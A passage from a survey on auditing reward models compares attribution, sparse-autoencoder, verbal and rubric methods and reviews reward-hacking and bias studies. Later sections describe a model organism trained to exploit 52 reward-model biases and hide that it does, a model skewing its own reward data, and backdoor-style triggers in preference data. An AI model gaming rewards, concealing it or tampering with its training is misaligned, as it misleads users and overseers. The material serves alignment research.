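With $c = 1/9$, for example, LIME gives the three sentences effects of 0.2, 0.2 and 1, the same as bubbles at $p = 0.9$. Standard versions of LIME use other weights, so the match is usually only approximate. But adjusting how heavily LIME weights samples near the original is much the same choice as adjusting $p$.

These methods also share the problem of broken text. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) avoids a similar problem in an image classifier that calculates a separate likelihood for each piece of a picture. The method computes all the likelihoods from the intact picture, then leaves some out of the total. A standard reward model returns only one number for the whole response, so it has no separate scores to leave out.

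### From bubbles to Banzhaf and Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. A sentence's Shapley value is the change in the response's score when that sentence is added, averaged over every order in which the sentences could be added one at a time to an empty page. In the example, A adds 2 points when it comes before B and nothing when it comes after. Each case occurs in three of the six orders, so A's value is 1. B's value is also 1 by symmetry, and C's is 1 because it always adds 1 point.

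Random arrival times show how this relates to bubbles. Give each sentence an independent arrival time, spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that every order is equally likely. If A arrives at time $p$, each of the others is already there with probability $p$. A's average contribution at that moment is its bubbles effect at $p$:

$$\beta_i(p) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} p^{|S|}(1-p)^{n-1-|S|}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

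Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts and $v(S)$ is the score when only the parts in $S$ are shown. Since all arrival times are equally likely, the Shapley value is the average over $p$:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \beta_i(p)\, dp$$

*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes this result to Guillermo Owen. For sentence A, $\beta_A(p) = 2(1-p)$, which averages to 1 over $p$.

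*Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) describes the Banzhaf value as a part's average contribution when every combination of the other parts is equally likely. Combinations are equally likely at $p = 0.5$, so a bubbles experiment with that setting estimates the Banzhaf value with only sampling error. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) gives both results in a more general form. It also shows that averaging over a separate random probability for each part gives the Banzhaf value again. The Shapley value requires all parts to share the same $p$ on any one trial.

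The methods differ in how much of the rest of the response they show.

| Method | Value of $p$ | Effect of A if either A or B is enough | Effect of A if both are necessary | Effect of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing one sentence alone | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley | Average from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Banzhaf and Shapley values agree here, but they differ when more than two sentences repeat each other. In an earlier example, a reward model gave one point if a flattering phrase appeared anywhere in a ten-sentence response, with no more for repeats. If all ten sentences contain the phrase, each has a Banzhaf value of about 0.002 and a Shapley value of 0.1. The ten Shapley values add up to the full point, while the Banzhaf values add up to about 0.02. This gives Shapley values an advantage for an auditor who doesn't know in advance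 how often a response repeats itself.

A gets 1 for both a repeated answer and a two-step argument, so telling them apart still requires measuring an interaction. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) proves that the Shapley interaction of two parts is also an average over $p$ of the interaction that bubbles would measure. *Faith-Shap* (2022) gives the same formula. The interaction between A and B is −2 or +2, depending on the case, and is the same at every $p$, so averaging doesn't change it.

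The formula for Shapley values closely resembles the one for integrated gradients. The coefficient $\beta_i(p)$ is the slope of the expected score with respect to the probability of keeping part $i$, and the Shapley value averages that slope along the line from the empty response to the complete one. Unlike the points in integrated gradients, the points along this line are mixtures of texts that the reward model can score, even if many of the texts read badly.

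Averaging over all $p$ requires only a few values of $p$. With $n$ parts, $\beta_i(p)$ is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $n-1$, so for ten sentences, standard numerical integration gives the exact average from five well-chosen values, apart from sampling error in the scores at each value. An auditor who runs bubbles at several values of $p$ to see which sentences duplicate one another can therefore get the Shapley values with little extra work.

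The drawback is that many trials use broken text. When $p$ varies evenly from 0 to 1, a ten-sentence response is equally likely to keep any number of sentences from none to ten, so about 45% of trials show four or fewer. An auditor could instead average over $p$ from 0.8 to 1, which gives 0.2 for A and 1 for C, but the effects would no longer add up to the score.

Researchers have already applied Shapley values to reward models, mainly to improve training. The earlier method *SCAR* uses them to divide a reward model's score among the parts of a response, and *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses them to divide it among individual tokens. The 2025 paper's toy example is "I like apples", which scores 2.1. The method replaces words with a mask token and scores the sentence again, and the values of the three words add up to approximately the full score.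 Since only differences between scores are meaningful, the method actually divides the difference between the score of the full sentence and the score with every word masked.

Estimating Shapley values from random masks amounts to running bubbles at many values of $p$, so applying bubbles to sentences would be closer to existing work than the name suggests.

### Contributions inside the network

An auditor with the weights can also divide the score among the network's internal components. The final step of a standard reward model is a weighted sum, $r = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the network's last internal representation of the text. In a transformer, $h$ is a sum of contributions from each layer, apart from a final rescaling. The library *reward-lens* uses this decomposition to give every layer's attention block and feedforward block a share of the score. It also measures how the score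 changes when it replaces a block's output on the preferred response with that block's output on the rejected one.

The blocks' shares of the score disagreed badly with the effects of replacing their outputs. For one pair of responses in the helpfulness category, the last three feedforward blocks of a Skywork reward model had the largest shares, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. Replacing their outputs barely changed the score, while replacing the first feedforward block's output changed it by 30.31 points. Across all 64 blocks and three categories, the average rank correlation between share and effect was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. The test used only one pair per category, so the exact figures could easily change. Some disagreement is expected, because changing an early block also changes everything that later blocks compute from it. Still, shares that add up exactly to the score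 can be a poor guide to which components the score depends on.

*reward-lens* also looks for directions in the internal representation that correspond to concepts such as agreement or hedging, then adds each direction to the representation and measures the change in score. In the Skywork model, adding more of any of the six directions steadily raised the score. The slopes for confidence and hedging were similar (0.766 and 0.711), even though the two concepts are close to opposites. The directions probably share something more general, such as the quality of the examples used to find them. Each slope was also about 2.9 times the direction's alignment with $w$, so the experiment provided little information beyond the alignments.

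### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is meant to break a network's internal representation into more meaningful pieces. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the representation from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers or a language model then read the texts that activate a feature and name the feature. A good dictionary can contain features that nobody thought to look for.

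Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained two reward models, with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on some 102,000 pairs of responses related to safety. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's internal activations, with 16,384 features of which 64 could be active at once. To find the features related to safety, they compared each feature's total activation on the chosen responses, $h^+$, with its total on the rejected ones, $h^-$:

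$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

$C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all features, which stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety. On a random sample of 500 features, its ratings were identical to people's more than 80% of the time. The researchers kept 32 features.

They used these features to score the training pairs and removed the lowest-scoring 4%. Training reward models on the remaining data raised scores on the safety part of RewardBench from 92.30 to 94.20 for the smaller model and from 94.86 to 96.46 for the larger. Removing a random 4% gave 92.97 and 94.32. The features therefore contain useful information about the training data, though 4% was the best of the five removal rates tried.

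This is weaker evidence about what raises an existing reward model's score. A feature can be more active in chosen responses because it correlates with something else the reward model values. The names can also be misleading. GPT-4o described the top feature as content that engages in or promotes harm, yet its $s_i$ was 0.59, so it was more active in the chosen, safer responses. The feature may activate on any discussion of harm, including a refusal that explains why a request is harmful.

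Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the dictionary into a new reward model, called SARM. They train a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama model, discard the layers above it, and train the rest to score responses with a weighted sum of the features:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The explanation is exact because the reward model calculates its score this way. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety feature, scores for good responses to safety prompts rose, while scores for other responses hardly changed. The largest SARM, with about 4 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model roughly twice its size, so the interpretable design didn't reduce accuracy in this test. Replacing the learned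 dictionary with random starting values lowered SARM's score to 68.4.

Someone still has to work out what each feature means. GPT-4o labelled one positively weighted feature "ethical considerations", but one of the three sample texts that activated it was a standard offer to answer further questions. If the feature responds to such offers in general, the model could be rewarding a stock phrase rather than ethical considerations. Adding the phrase to responses at random would test this.

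SARM also explains only its own scores, so an auditor can't use it to find out why a different reward model, perhaps one already in use, gives the scores it does. *SparseRM* (2025) likewise uses sparse autoencoder features to train a new reward model. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward function and then breaks that reconstruction into features, so its explanation is only as good as the reconstruction.

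Sparse autoencoders have much greater practical requirements than reverse correlation. *SAFER* needs access to internal activations, so it cannot be used on a reward model available only as a service. *reward-lens* estimates that training a sparse autoencoder on one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 8 to 24 hours on a single high-end processor. Once it is trained, finding the active features in a new response takes only one pass, so the training time may be reasonable for an auditor with thousands of responses to explain.

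### Explanations in words

Explanations in words can describe properties of a whole response without access to the weights. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) start with two responses and the reward model's preference between them. A language model rewrites the responses along 15 fixed attributes, such as clarity and correctness, and the reward model compares the new versions. If making the preferred response less clear reverses the preference, clarity helps explain the original preference. A change that leaves the preference in place suggests that the attribute mattered less for that pair.

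Whether a preference reverses depends on both the attribute's effect and the gap between the two scores. If a loss of clarity lowers the preferred response's score by 0.3 points, it will reverse the preference when the gap is 0.2 but not when it is 0.8. An auditor who counts reversals could conclude that clarity matters more on one topic than another only because the first topic has pairs with closer scores. Comparing scores avoids this. The rewrites can also have side effects, which Reber and colleagues try to cancel by rewriting twice.

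*RewardExplainer* (September 2026) drops the fixed list and instead trains a language model to read a pair of responses and describe, in a short phrase, what the reward model prefers about the higher-scoring one. To test a description, a second language model adds the described feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. The explainer then learns to produce descriptions like those that passed both tests.

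The researchers tested three descriptions for each of 300 new pairs. For each reward model, the table shows how many passed both tests with the best of three versions of the explainer.

| Reward model | Contrastive explanations | GPT-4o | *RewardExplainer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.05% | 35.57% | 48.44% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 23.10% | 35.00% | 41.43% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.22% | 38.11% | 45.32% |

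This is a clear improvement, but more than half of the explanations still failed at least one test. The comparison also favours the new method somewhat, because its training rewarded success on the same kind of test. The contrastive method had to use three of its fixed attributes for each pair, and a broad attribute such as clarity may not separate two particular responses. Its low figures therefore don't show that it works poorly for its own purpose of exploring how a preference responds to known attributes.

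Testing a description in both directions can reveal a difference that a single average of the two effects would hide. According to one description, the reward model prefers a response that asks which type of wave the user means. The description passed both tests, but adding this question to the worse response raised its score by 2.47 points, from −4.156 to −1.688, while removing it from the better response lowered the score by only 0.31. The rewrite that added the question also replaced an irrelevant one about water waves on the moon, which probably accounts for much of the larger change.

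*RewardExplainer* can also suggest biases that a fixed list would leave out. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers identified six candidates. These include familiar biases, such as padding and polished language, and more specific ones, such as repeating details from the user's question or adding a precise-sounding confidence range. Training the reward model on examples in which the worse response had one of these features raised its average score on a reward-hacking benchmark from 70.22 to 78.70. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.22, so the discovered biases account for only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points gained.

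### A rubric that agrees with the reward model

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe ARGO, an OpenAI method that summarises a reward model as a written rubric. A language model proposes rubrics, and a separate language model uses each one to judge pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning then favours the rubrics that best reproduce the reward model's preferences. Formally, ARGO looks for the rubric that minimises

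$$E\big[\text{KL}\big(P_{\text{reward model}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x),\; P_{\text{judge}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, \text{rubric})\big)\big]$$

where KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

The researchers applied the method to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of ordinary users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for ordinary users rewarded concrete output, such as working code or a list of names, even when it contained small errors. It also rewarded a confident tone and accepting the user's assumptions. The rubric for experts put more weight on accuracy and penalised long menus of options. In a separate test on web pages, the reward model preferred a page with a better layout even though its buttons were broken.

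For ordinary users, rubrics trained on the reward model's preferences were about 76% accurate on new pairs, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' own choices. Sodhi and colleagues think this is because the reward model smooths out noise in people's choices. If both figures measure agreement with the reward model, part of the gap would also exist because only the first set of rubrics was trained to match it.

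Agreement of 76% is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a rubric's criteria cause the reward model's preferences. Suppose a reward model always prefers the longer response, and in 80 of 100 pairs the longer response also contains more examples. A rubric that ranks responses by their number of examples will agree with the reward model on those 80 pairs. But if we add an example to a response and cut the same number of words elsewhere, the rubric ranks the new version higher while the reward model's score stays the same.

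*RewardExplainer* shows that a description can help predict a preference without naming what changes the score. On FsfairX, descriptions from its best explainer let a language model identify the preferred response 91.56% of the time, but only 48.44% of them passed both tests. For contrastive explanations, the figures were 74.47% and 21.05%.

A rubric's scores also depend on the language model that applies it. Early expert rubrics in ARGO contained explicit weights and rules for capping scores. Later ones dropped most of these and left the judge to combine the criteria, which improved accuracy. Some of that accuracy may therefore come from the judge's own preferences, which the written rubric doesn't record.

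*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) shows the difference between association and use in text classifiers. In a dataset for judging whether two sentences contradict each other, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. The method has a language model propose such patterns, checks which ones are associated with the labels, and then edits them out to see whether the classifier's answer changes. These edits confirmed that BERT used nine of ten associated patterns and RoBERTa only six, even though both had learned from the same data. In a test on sentiment classifiers, the edits confirmed none. Ravuru and Srivastava also found patterns in RewardBench 2 but didn't run the editing test there, so those patterns are only candidates for what a reward model rewards.

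### Choosing between the methods

The table compares what each method needs and what its results can support. Even a causal method may support only a narrow conclusion. For example, leave-one-out measures only the effect of a single deletion.

| Method | Access | Main cost | What it explains | Does it measure the effect of real edits? | Can it find features nobody listed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
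| Gradients | Weights | One forward and backward pass | Tokens | No | Yes, within the response |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | A few dozen passes or more | Tokens | No | Yes, within the response |
| Leave-one-out | Scores | One score per part, plus one | Parts of a response | Yes | Yes, within the response |
| LIME, RISE and Shapley values | Scores | Dozens to thousands of scores | Parts of a response | Yes, averaged over incomplete responses | Yes, within the response |
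| Sparse autoencoders | Weights | Hours of training, then one pass per response | Internal features | Only with a further experiment | Yes |
| Contrastive explanations | Preferences | Rewrites for up to 15 attributes per pair | Attributes | Yes, apart from side effects of rewriting | No |
| *RewardExplainer* | Scores | Training, plus two rewrites per test | Described features | Yes, when it runs both tests | Yes |
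| ARGO | Preference probabilities | Reinforcement learning and many judgements | Criteria for a whole domain | No | Yes |
| Bubbles | Scores | 11 to about 1,000 scores for ten sentences | Parts of a response | Yes, averaged over incomplete responses | Yes, within the response |
| Random word changes | Scores | Hundreds to thousands of scores | Words and phrases | Yes | Yes, among the words tried |
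| Random attribute changes | Scores | 16 rewrites per response for four attributes | Attributes | Yes, apart from side effects of rewriting | No |

Attribution methods are a strong choice for explaining a reward model's score on a single response. An auditor who has the weights can use gradients to get a quick first guess at which parts of the response matter. An auditor who doesn't can use LIME or Shapley values, which already do most of what bubbles would do and have mature software and more efficient estimators. Anyone who runs bubbles on sentences without looking at this work would probably repeat much of it.

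Reverse correlation has more to offer in experimental design and interpretation. Perception researchers have spent decades studying how hiding part of a stimulus affects an observer and how to tell a real pattern from noise. That work gives an auditor reason to report $p$, vary it, and check whether hiding text has changed what the reward model responds to. Users of LIME often treat the equivalent settings as technical details. Some reverse correlation methods also add new material to a response, which attribution methods normally don't do.

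Learned explanations are better at discovering broad features. Random masks and random words would be unlikely to reveal a preference for precise-sounding confidence ranges, because someone has to write a sensible range into the response. *RewardExplainer* found such a preference by comparing ordinary responses. But learned explanations are often wrong about what changes the score, and random variation is a good way to check them.

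The six candidate biases for RM-Mistral-7B would make a reasonable test. *RewardExplainer* added and removed features one at a time, so it couldn't measure how they interact. An auditor could write all 64 combinations of these features for each response in a new set. The 32 combinations with an even number of features would be enough to separate each feature's individual effect and every pairwise interaction, provided that interactions among four or more features are negligible. Assertive wording and a stated confidence range are worth examining together because each may raise the score separately, but a response that sounds certain and then states 80% confidence could easily score lower than a response with only one of these features.

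## What reward hacking studies find that random variation misses

Reverse correlation estimates a feature's average effect on a reward model's score across the variations an experimenter samples. Training a language model on the reward model's scores makes high-scoring responses more common and then samples again. A feature too rare to appear in an experiment can therefore become common in the trained model's responses.

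### Sampling and optimising

Suppose one in 10,000 variants of a response contains some feature. The chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 trials is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.095$$

or about 10%. If it does appear, it will probably appear only once, and one high score says little about which of that variant's many changes caused it.

Training usually balances the score against a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\beta$ set the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best trained model writes $y$ with probability

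$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If a feature adds $a$ points to the score and is otherwise unrelated to it, training multiplies the feature's odds by $e^{a/\beta}$. With $a = 2.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, that factor is about 22,000, so a feature found in one response in 10,000 ends up in about 69% of responses. The table compares this with the number of random trials needed to measure the same effect, assuming the rest of the response gives the scores a spread of one point.

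| How often the feature occurs | Trials for a standard error of 0.5 | Share of responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 44 | Over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | About 400 | Over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 4,000 | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 40,000 | 69% |

Real training may fall well short of this, because it also learns from samples and can't reinforce a feature that never appears. But a training run that samples 100,000 responses would produce this feature about ten times at the original rate, and each appearance makes the next more likely. Training can also reinforce the feature without anyone identifying it.

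Random variation can easily explain why some unusual responses score highly. Suppose a very high score takes ten changes, each present in a tenth of the variants. All ten will almost never occur together. But if each change raises the score by itself, 1,000 trials will contain about 100 examples of each, enough for the experiment to find them all. If the changes help only in combination, both the experiment and training will struggle to find them.

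### When more optimisation makes responses worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges, who would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the larger model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

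They used the KL divergence to measure how far the language model had moved. Let $d$ be its square root. For best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, the larger model's score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(A - Bd)$$

which peaks at $d = A/(2B)$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to 60,000. Best-of-60,000 has a divergence of about 10. Putting a one-in-10,000 feature into every response takes a divergence of $\log 10{,}000$, about 9.2, so their experiments went far enough to make very rare features common.

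Length accounted for much of what training exploited in those years. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) grouped responses by length and compared scores before and after training within each group. On one set of long-form questions, the average score rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 among responses of similar length. On technical questions, longer responses explained a little under half of the gain. They also trained a language model with length as the only reward. On the long-form questions, simulated judges preferred its responses to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained with the real reward model.

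*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended both results. It finds a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. They found that it grows roughly in proportion to

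$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the limit on the divergence. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\log M$ from 10.3 to 12.6, which allows only about 11% more improvement. Collecting more preferences is therefore a slow way to make a reward model safe to optimise further. An auditor who tests only ordinary responses is also testing the reward model where it is probably most reliable.

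### An automated search for biases

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search for unusual preferences without training a language model against the reward model. They count an attribute as a bias if adding it raises the reward model's average score but a language model judge, standing in for people, usually prefers the version without it.

The search covers one topic at a time. A language model reads several responses to the same prompt, along with their scores, and suggests attributes that seem to go with high scores. Merging similar suggestions leaves 64 candidates. Another language model then adds each attribute to existing responses while changing as little else as possible, and the reward model and the judge evaluate the edited responses. The search keeps the 16 candidates that do best on the two criteria together and asks a language model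 for four variations of each, which gives 64 candidates for the next round. Over five rounds, the search tests 320 attributes.

Wang and colleagues applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, on 20 topics. Seven of the topics produced 17 candidates in total. In a final test on unseen prompts, three different language models did the rewriting, and 10 of the 17 met both criteria.

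The 17 candidates included ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!", quoting a named official without a source, and responding to a request for help with unethical behaviour by describing the mistakes that get people caught. Five of the 17 appeared in 0.0% of ordinary responses, and three more appeared in 2% or less. An auditor who randomly hid parts of ordinary responses would have had almost no chance of measuring these.

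What the search finds also depends on the topic of the prompts. In a separate check of formatting, the reward model preferred only bold text across a broad mix of prompts, but it also strongly preferred lists when users asked for a how-to guide. Averaging over all prompts would have hidden the preference for lists.

Wang and colleagues compare each original response with a single rewrite, so they don't have double rewriting's protection against side effects. Using three rewriters helps, but all three could introduce the same side effect. Several of the original responses they print are bare refusals, such as "I can't help with that." Adding almost any relevant sentence to such a short refusal might raise its score.

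Repeating the variation over several rounds seems to help. With the same total of 320 attributes, five rounds did better than three, and three did better than testing all the attributes at once. But each version ran only once, so the ranking could easily change if the tests were repeated.

### From one typo to triple spaces

On prompts asking for the assistant's opinion on politics, the reward model often preferred responses with three spaces between words. The search came to include typographical errors because one of the sampled responses contained a typo.

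| Round | Attribute | Average change in score | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two attributes lowered the score. They probably survived because the judge almost never preferred them, so they did well on the second criterion. A search guided only by the reward model's score might have dropped them and never tried extra spaces. Each round used different prompts, so the fall from 0.91 to 0.41 doesn't necessarily mean triple spacing has a weaker effect.

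Random variation could find this preference only if the experimenter thought to vary the spaces. Choosing normal or wide spacing for each gap by coin flip would reveal the effect if each wide gap adds a little to the score. But if the reward model responds only when every gap is wide, a response with 50 gaps would show the effect about once in $2^{50}$ trials, or roughly a quadrillion. Changing all the gaps together solves this problem, but the experimenter has to think of doing so.

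A finding that matters more for users concerns questions about plausible events that never happened. For these questions, the search proposed quoting an official without a source as an attribute. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was a narrow case of a broader preference, so they wrote their own attribute, which was to include specific false details about the event that were not obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the score by an average of 2.52 points, but the judge preferred the invented version only 16% of the time.

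### What newer reward models get wrong

Known biases persist, but some have changed direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, one older and four much more recent. They measured length bias with maths problems because a correct answer can be short or long. Each problem had a short correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a correct answer nearly three times as long.

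A reward model without length bias would prefer the correct answer equally often whether that answer was long or short. The older model preferred the correct answer more often when it was long. Several of the newer models preferred it less often when it was long, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above it. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. An auditor who assumes that every reward model scores long answers higher would now often be wrong.

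All five models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues started the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models even scored wrong answers higher when they were stated plainly than when they were hedged.

Random switches would work well for studying this. With one switch for correctness and one for hedging, each question needs only four versions. Hedging should lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one, so a good reward model would show an interaction between correctness and hedging.

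To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used questions that each reward model could answer correctly by itself, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models favored the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. One newer model did so 58% of the time, nearly as often as the older one.

They then tried to remove each bias from the reward model's internal representation of the text. For hedging, they averaged the representations of hedged answers and of plain ones, took the difference, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction $p$. The correction removes the part of each representation $h$ that lies along it:

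$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\, p$$

This reduced the biases for length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list. General accuracy fell only slightly, at worst from 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2. The method did not work for sycophancy, because agreement with wrong suggestions fell only if agreement with correct ones also fell or something else got worse. This makes some sense, since agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. Like a single direction, a single number for the effect of agreement would not separate the two cases.

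Even the successful corrections did not help every model. Fein and colleagues also removed directions for stated confidence, then checked whether reward models preferred high confidence mainly on the questions they got right. The correlation between the preferred level of confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

### Correcting one bias and getting another

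Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty led to overconfidence even though the reward model's own preferences never changed. They trained a small Llama model on scores from a Skywork reward model, minus a penalty of up to eight points per 100 tokens. Compared with training without a penalty, the strongest penalty shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens and raised stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on open-ended trivia questions but stayed the same on multiple-choice questions.

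Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and a simplified model shows how it can happen. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed across the original language model's responses, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is a weighted sum of the two. Let $w$ hold the two weights and $\Sigma$ the features' variances and covariance. By the formula for the best trained model, training shifts the average length and confidence by

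$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma\, w$$

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reward has a weight of 1 on length and 0.5 on confidence. Longer responses tend to contain more hedging, so let the correlation between length and confidence be −0.4. Training raises length by $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$ and confidence by $0.5 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.1$. If developers then remove the weight on length, training lowers length by 0.2 and raises confidence by 0.5. Confidence rises five times as much with the same weight because the reward for length no longer reduces it. With no correlation, confidence would rise by 0.5 in both cases.

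Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction to the same reward model can succeed, cause a side effect, or reduce true quality, depending on which language model developers train. Every measurement on a fixed set of audit responses would be identical in all these cases, even if the auditor knew the true quality of each response. Reverse correlation experiments have this limitation as much as any benchmark does, because they also score texts chosen before training.

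The solution is to train language models with and without the correction, compare their responses, and track features other than the one being corrected. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of bias correction, and none reported enough to rule out substitution.

They also retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But comparing only responses to the same prompt showed that the four newer reward models now penalised length, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

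### Does a measured preference predict what training exploits?

In the simplified model, how far training moves a feature depends on the feature's weight, how much it varies in the language model's responses, and what else varies with it. An auditor who measures the reward model alone learns only the weight.

Two studies suggest that a language model may not pick up a reward model's preference until the training setup changes. Fein and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model prefers plain answers to hedged ones, and Lamparth and colleagues used the same reward model to train a language model. Training did not make the language model express more confidence until a length penalty lowered the reward for longer, more careful answers. The two studies measured confidence differently, so the comparison is not conclusive.

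Other studies show that a reward model's measured preferences carry over to language models' responses. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited a reward model to depend less on features such as length and sycophancy. Language models' responses were then less wordy and less sycophantic, both when the edited model chose among them and when it supplied the reward for training. A separate language model rated the quality of the responses as about the same.

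*Alignment Tampering* (2026) examines a language model that skews the preference data used to train its own reward model. In new pairs, the resulting reward model scored the biased response higher 76.9% of the time, by an average of 0.61 points. The researchers tried nine biases, including propaganda and product promotion, and best-of-$n$ sampling amplified all of them.

Training can also weaken a preference. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) altered training data so that a reward model would favour an odd pattern, such as a string of emojis, whenever a document contained a rare trigger. They found that reinforcement learning passed only part of this preference on to the language model. When 1% of the training data was altered, they could still identify 67% of the language models trained on it, with a false alarm rate of 10%. These studies differ too much in their methods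 to show whether training usually strengthens or weakens a preference.

A reward model's preference may also have no effect because the language model never produces the preferred feature. Wang and colleagues make this point about their results, and triple spacing seems a likely example. Developers can reasonably check for this by using best-of-$n$ sampling from the language model they plan to train. If a feature becomes more common as $n$ grows, training could probably make it more common too.

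OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that instead started with a habit and worked back to its cause. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the mentions of "goblin".

OpenAI then compared outputs from training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher on average for the outputs that mentioned the creatures. The habit also spread to responses without that personality, which OpenAI thinks happened partly because later training reused outputs that contained the words.

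An auditor would be very unlikely to list goblins in advance or find them by changing random words. Once training had made the word more common, a simple comparison was enough to identify the reward responsible. But that comparison was not randomised, and the outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways that the reward favoured. Adding and removing the creatures at random would have shown whether the reward favoured the goblins themselves or the playfulness that came with them.

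### A model that exploits 52 biases

In 2025, Anthropic researchers built a language model to exploit 52 biases that they attributed to reward models, and to hide that it was doing so. The biases included preferences for film recommendations, numbers with needless decimal places and chocolate in recipes. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public version from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents describing the biases. They then generated several responses to each prompt, used a language model to count how many relevant biases each response exploited, and trained their own model to prefer those with the highest counts. They left five biases out of this second stage.

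Training made the model exploit both the biases it was rewarded for and the five it was never rewarded for more often. Exposure to text saying that reward models give these features higher scores seems to have been enough to make the model exploit those five. Studying the reward used in training could not have predicted this, because that reward did not depend on them. The researchers designed the model to behave this way, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training has the same effect.

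Asking the model about its behaviour was also unreliable. At first its answers disclosed that it exploited the biases, but further training reduced these disclosures to nearly zero. Looking inside the network was more promising, as Sheshadri and colleagues found one internal feature that became active when the model exploited several different biases and when it processed the documents describing them.

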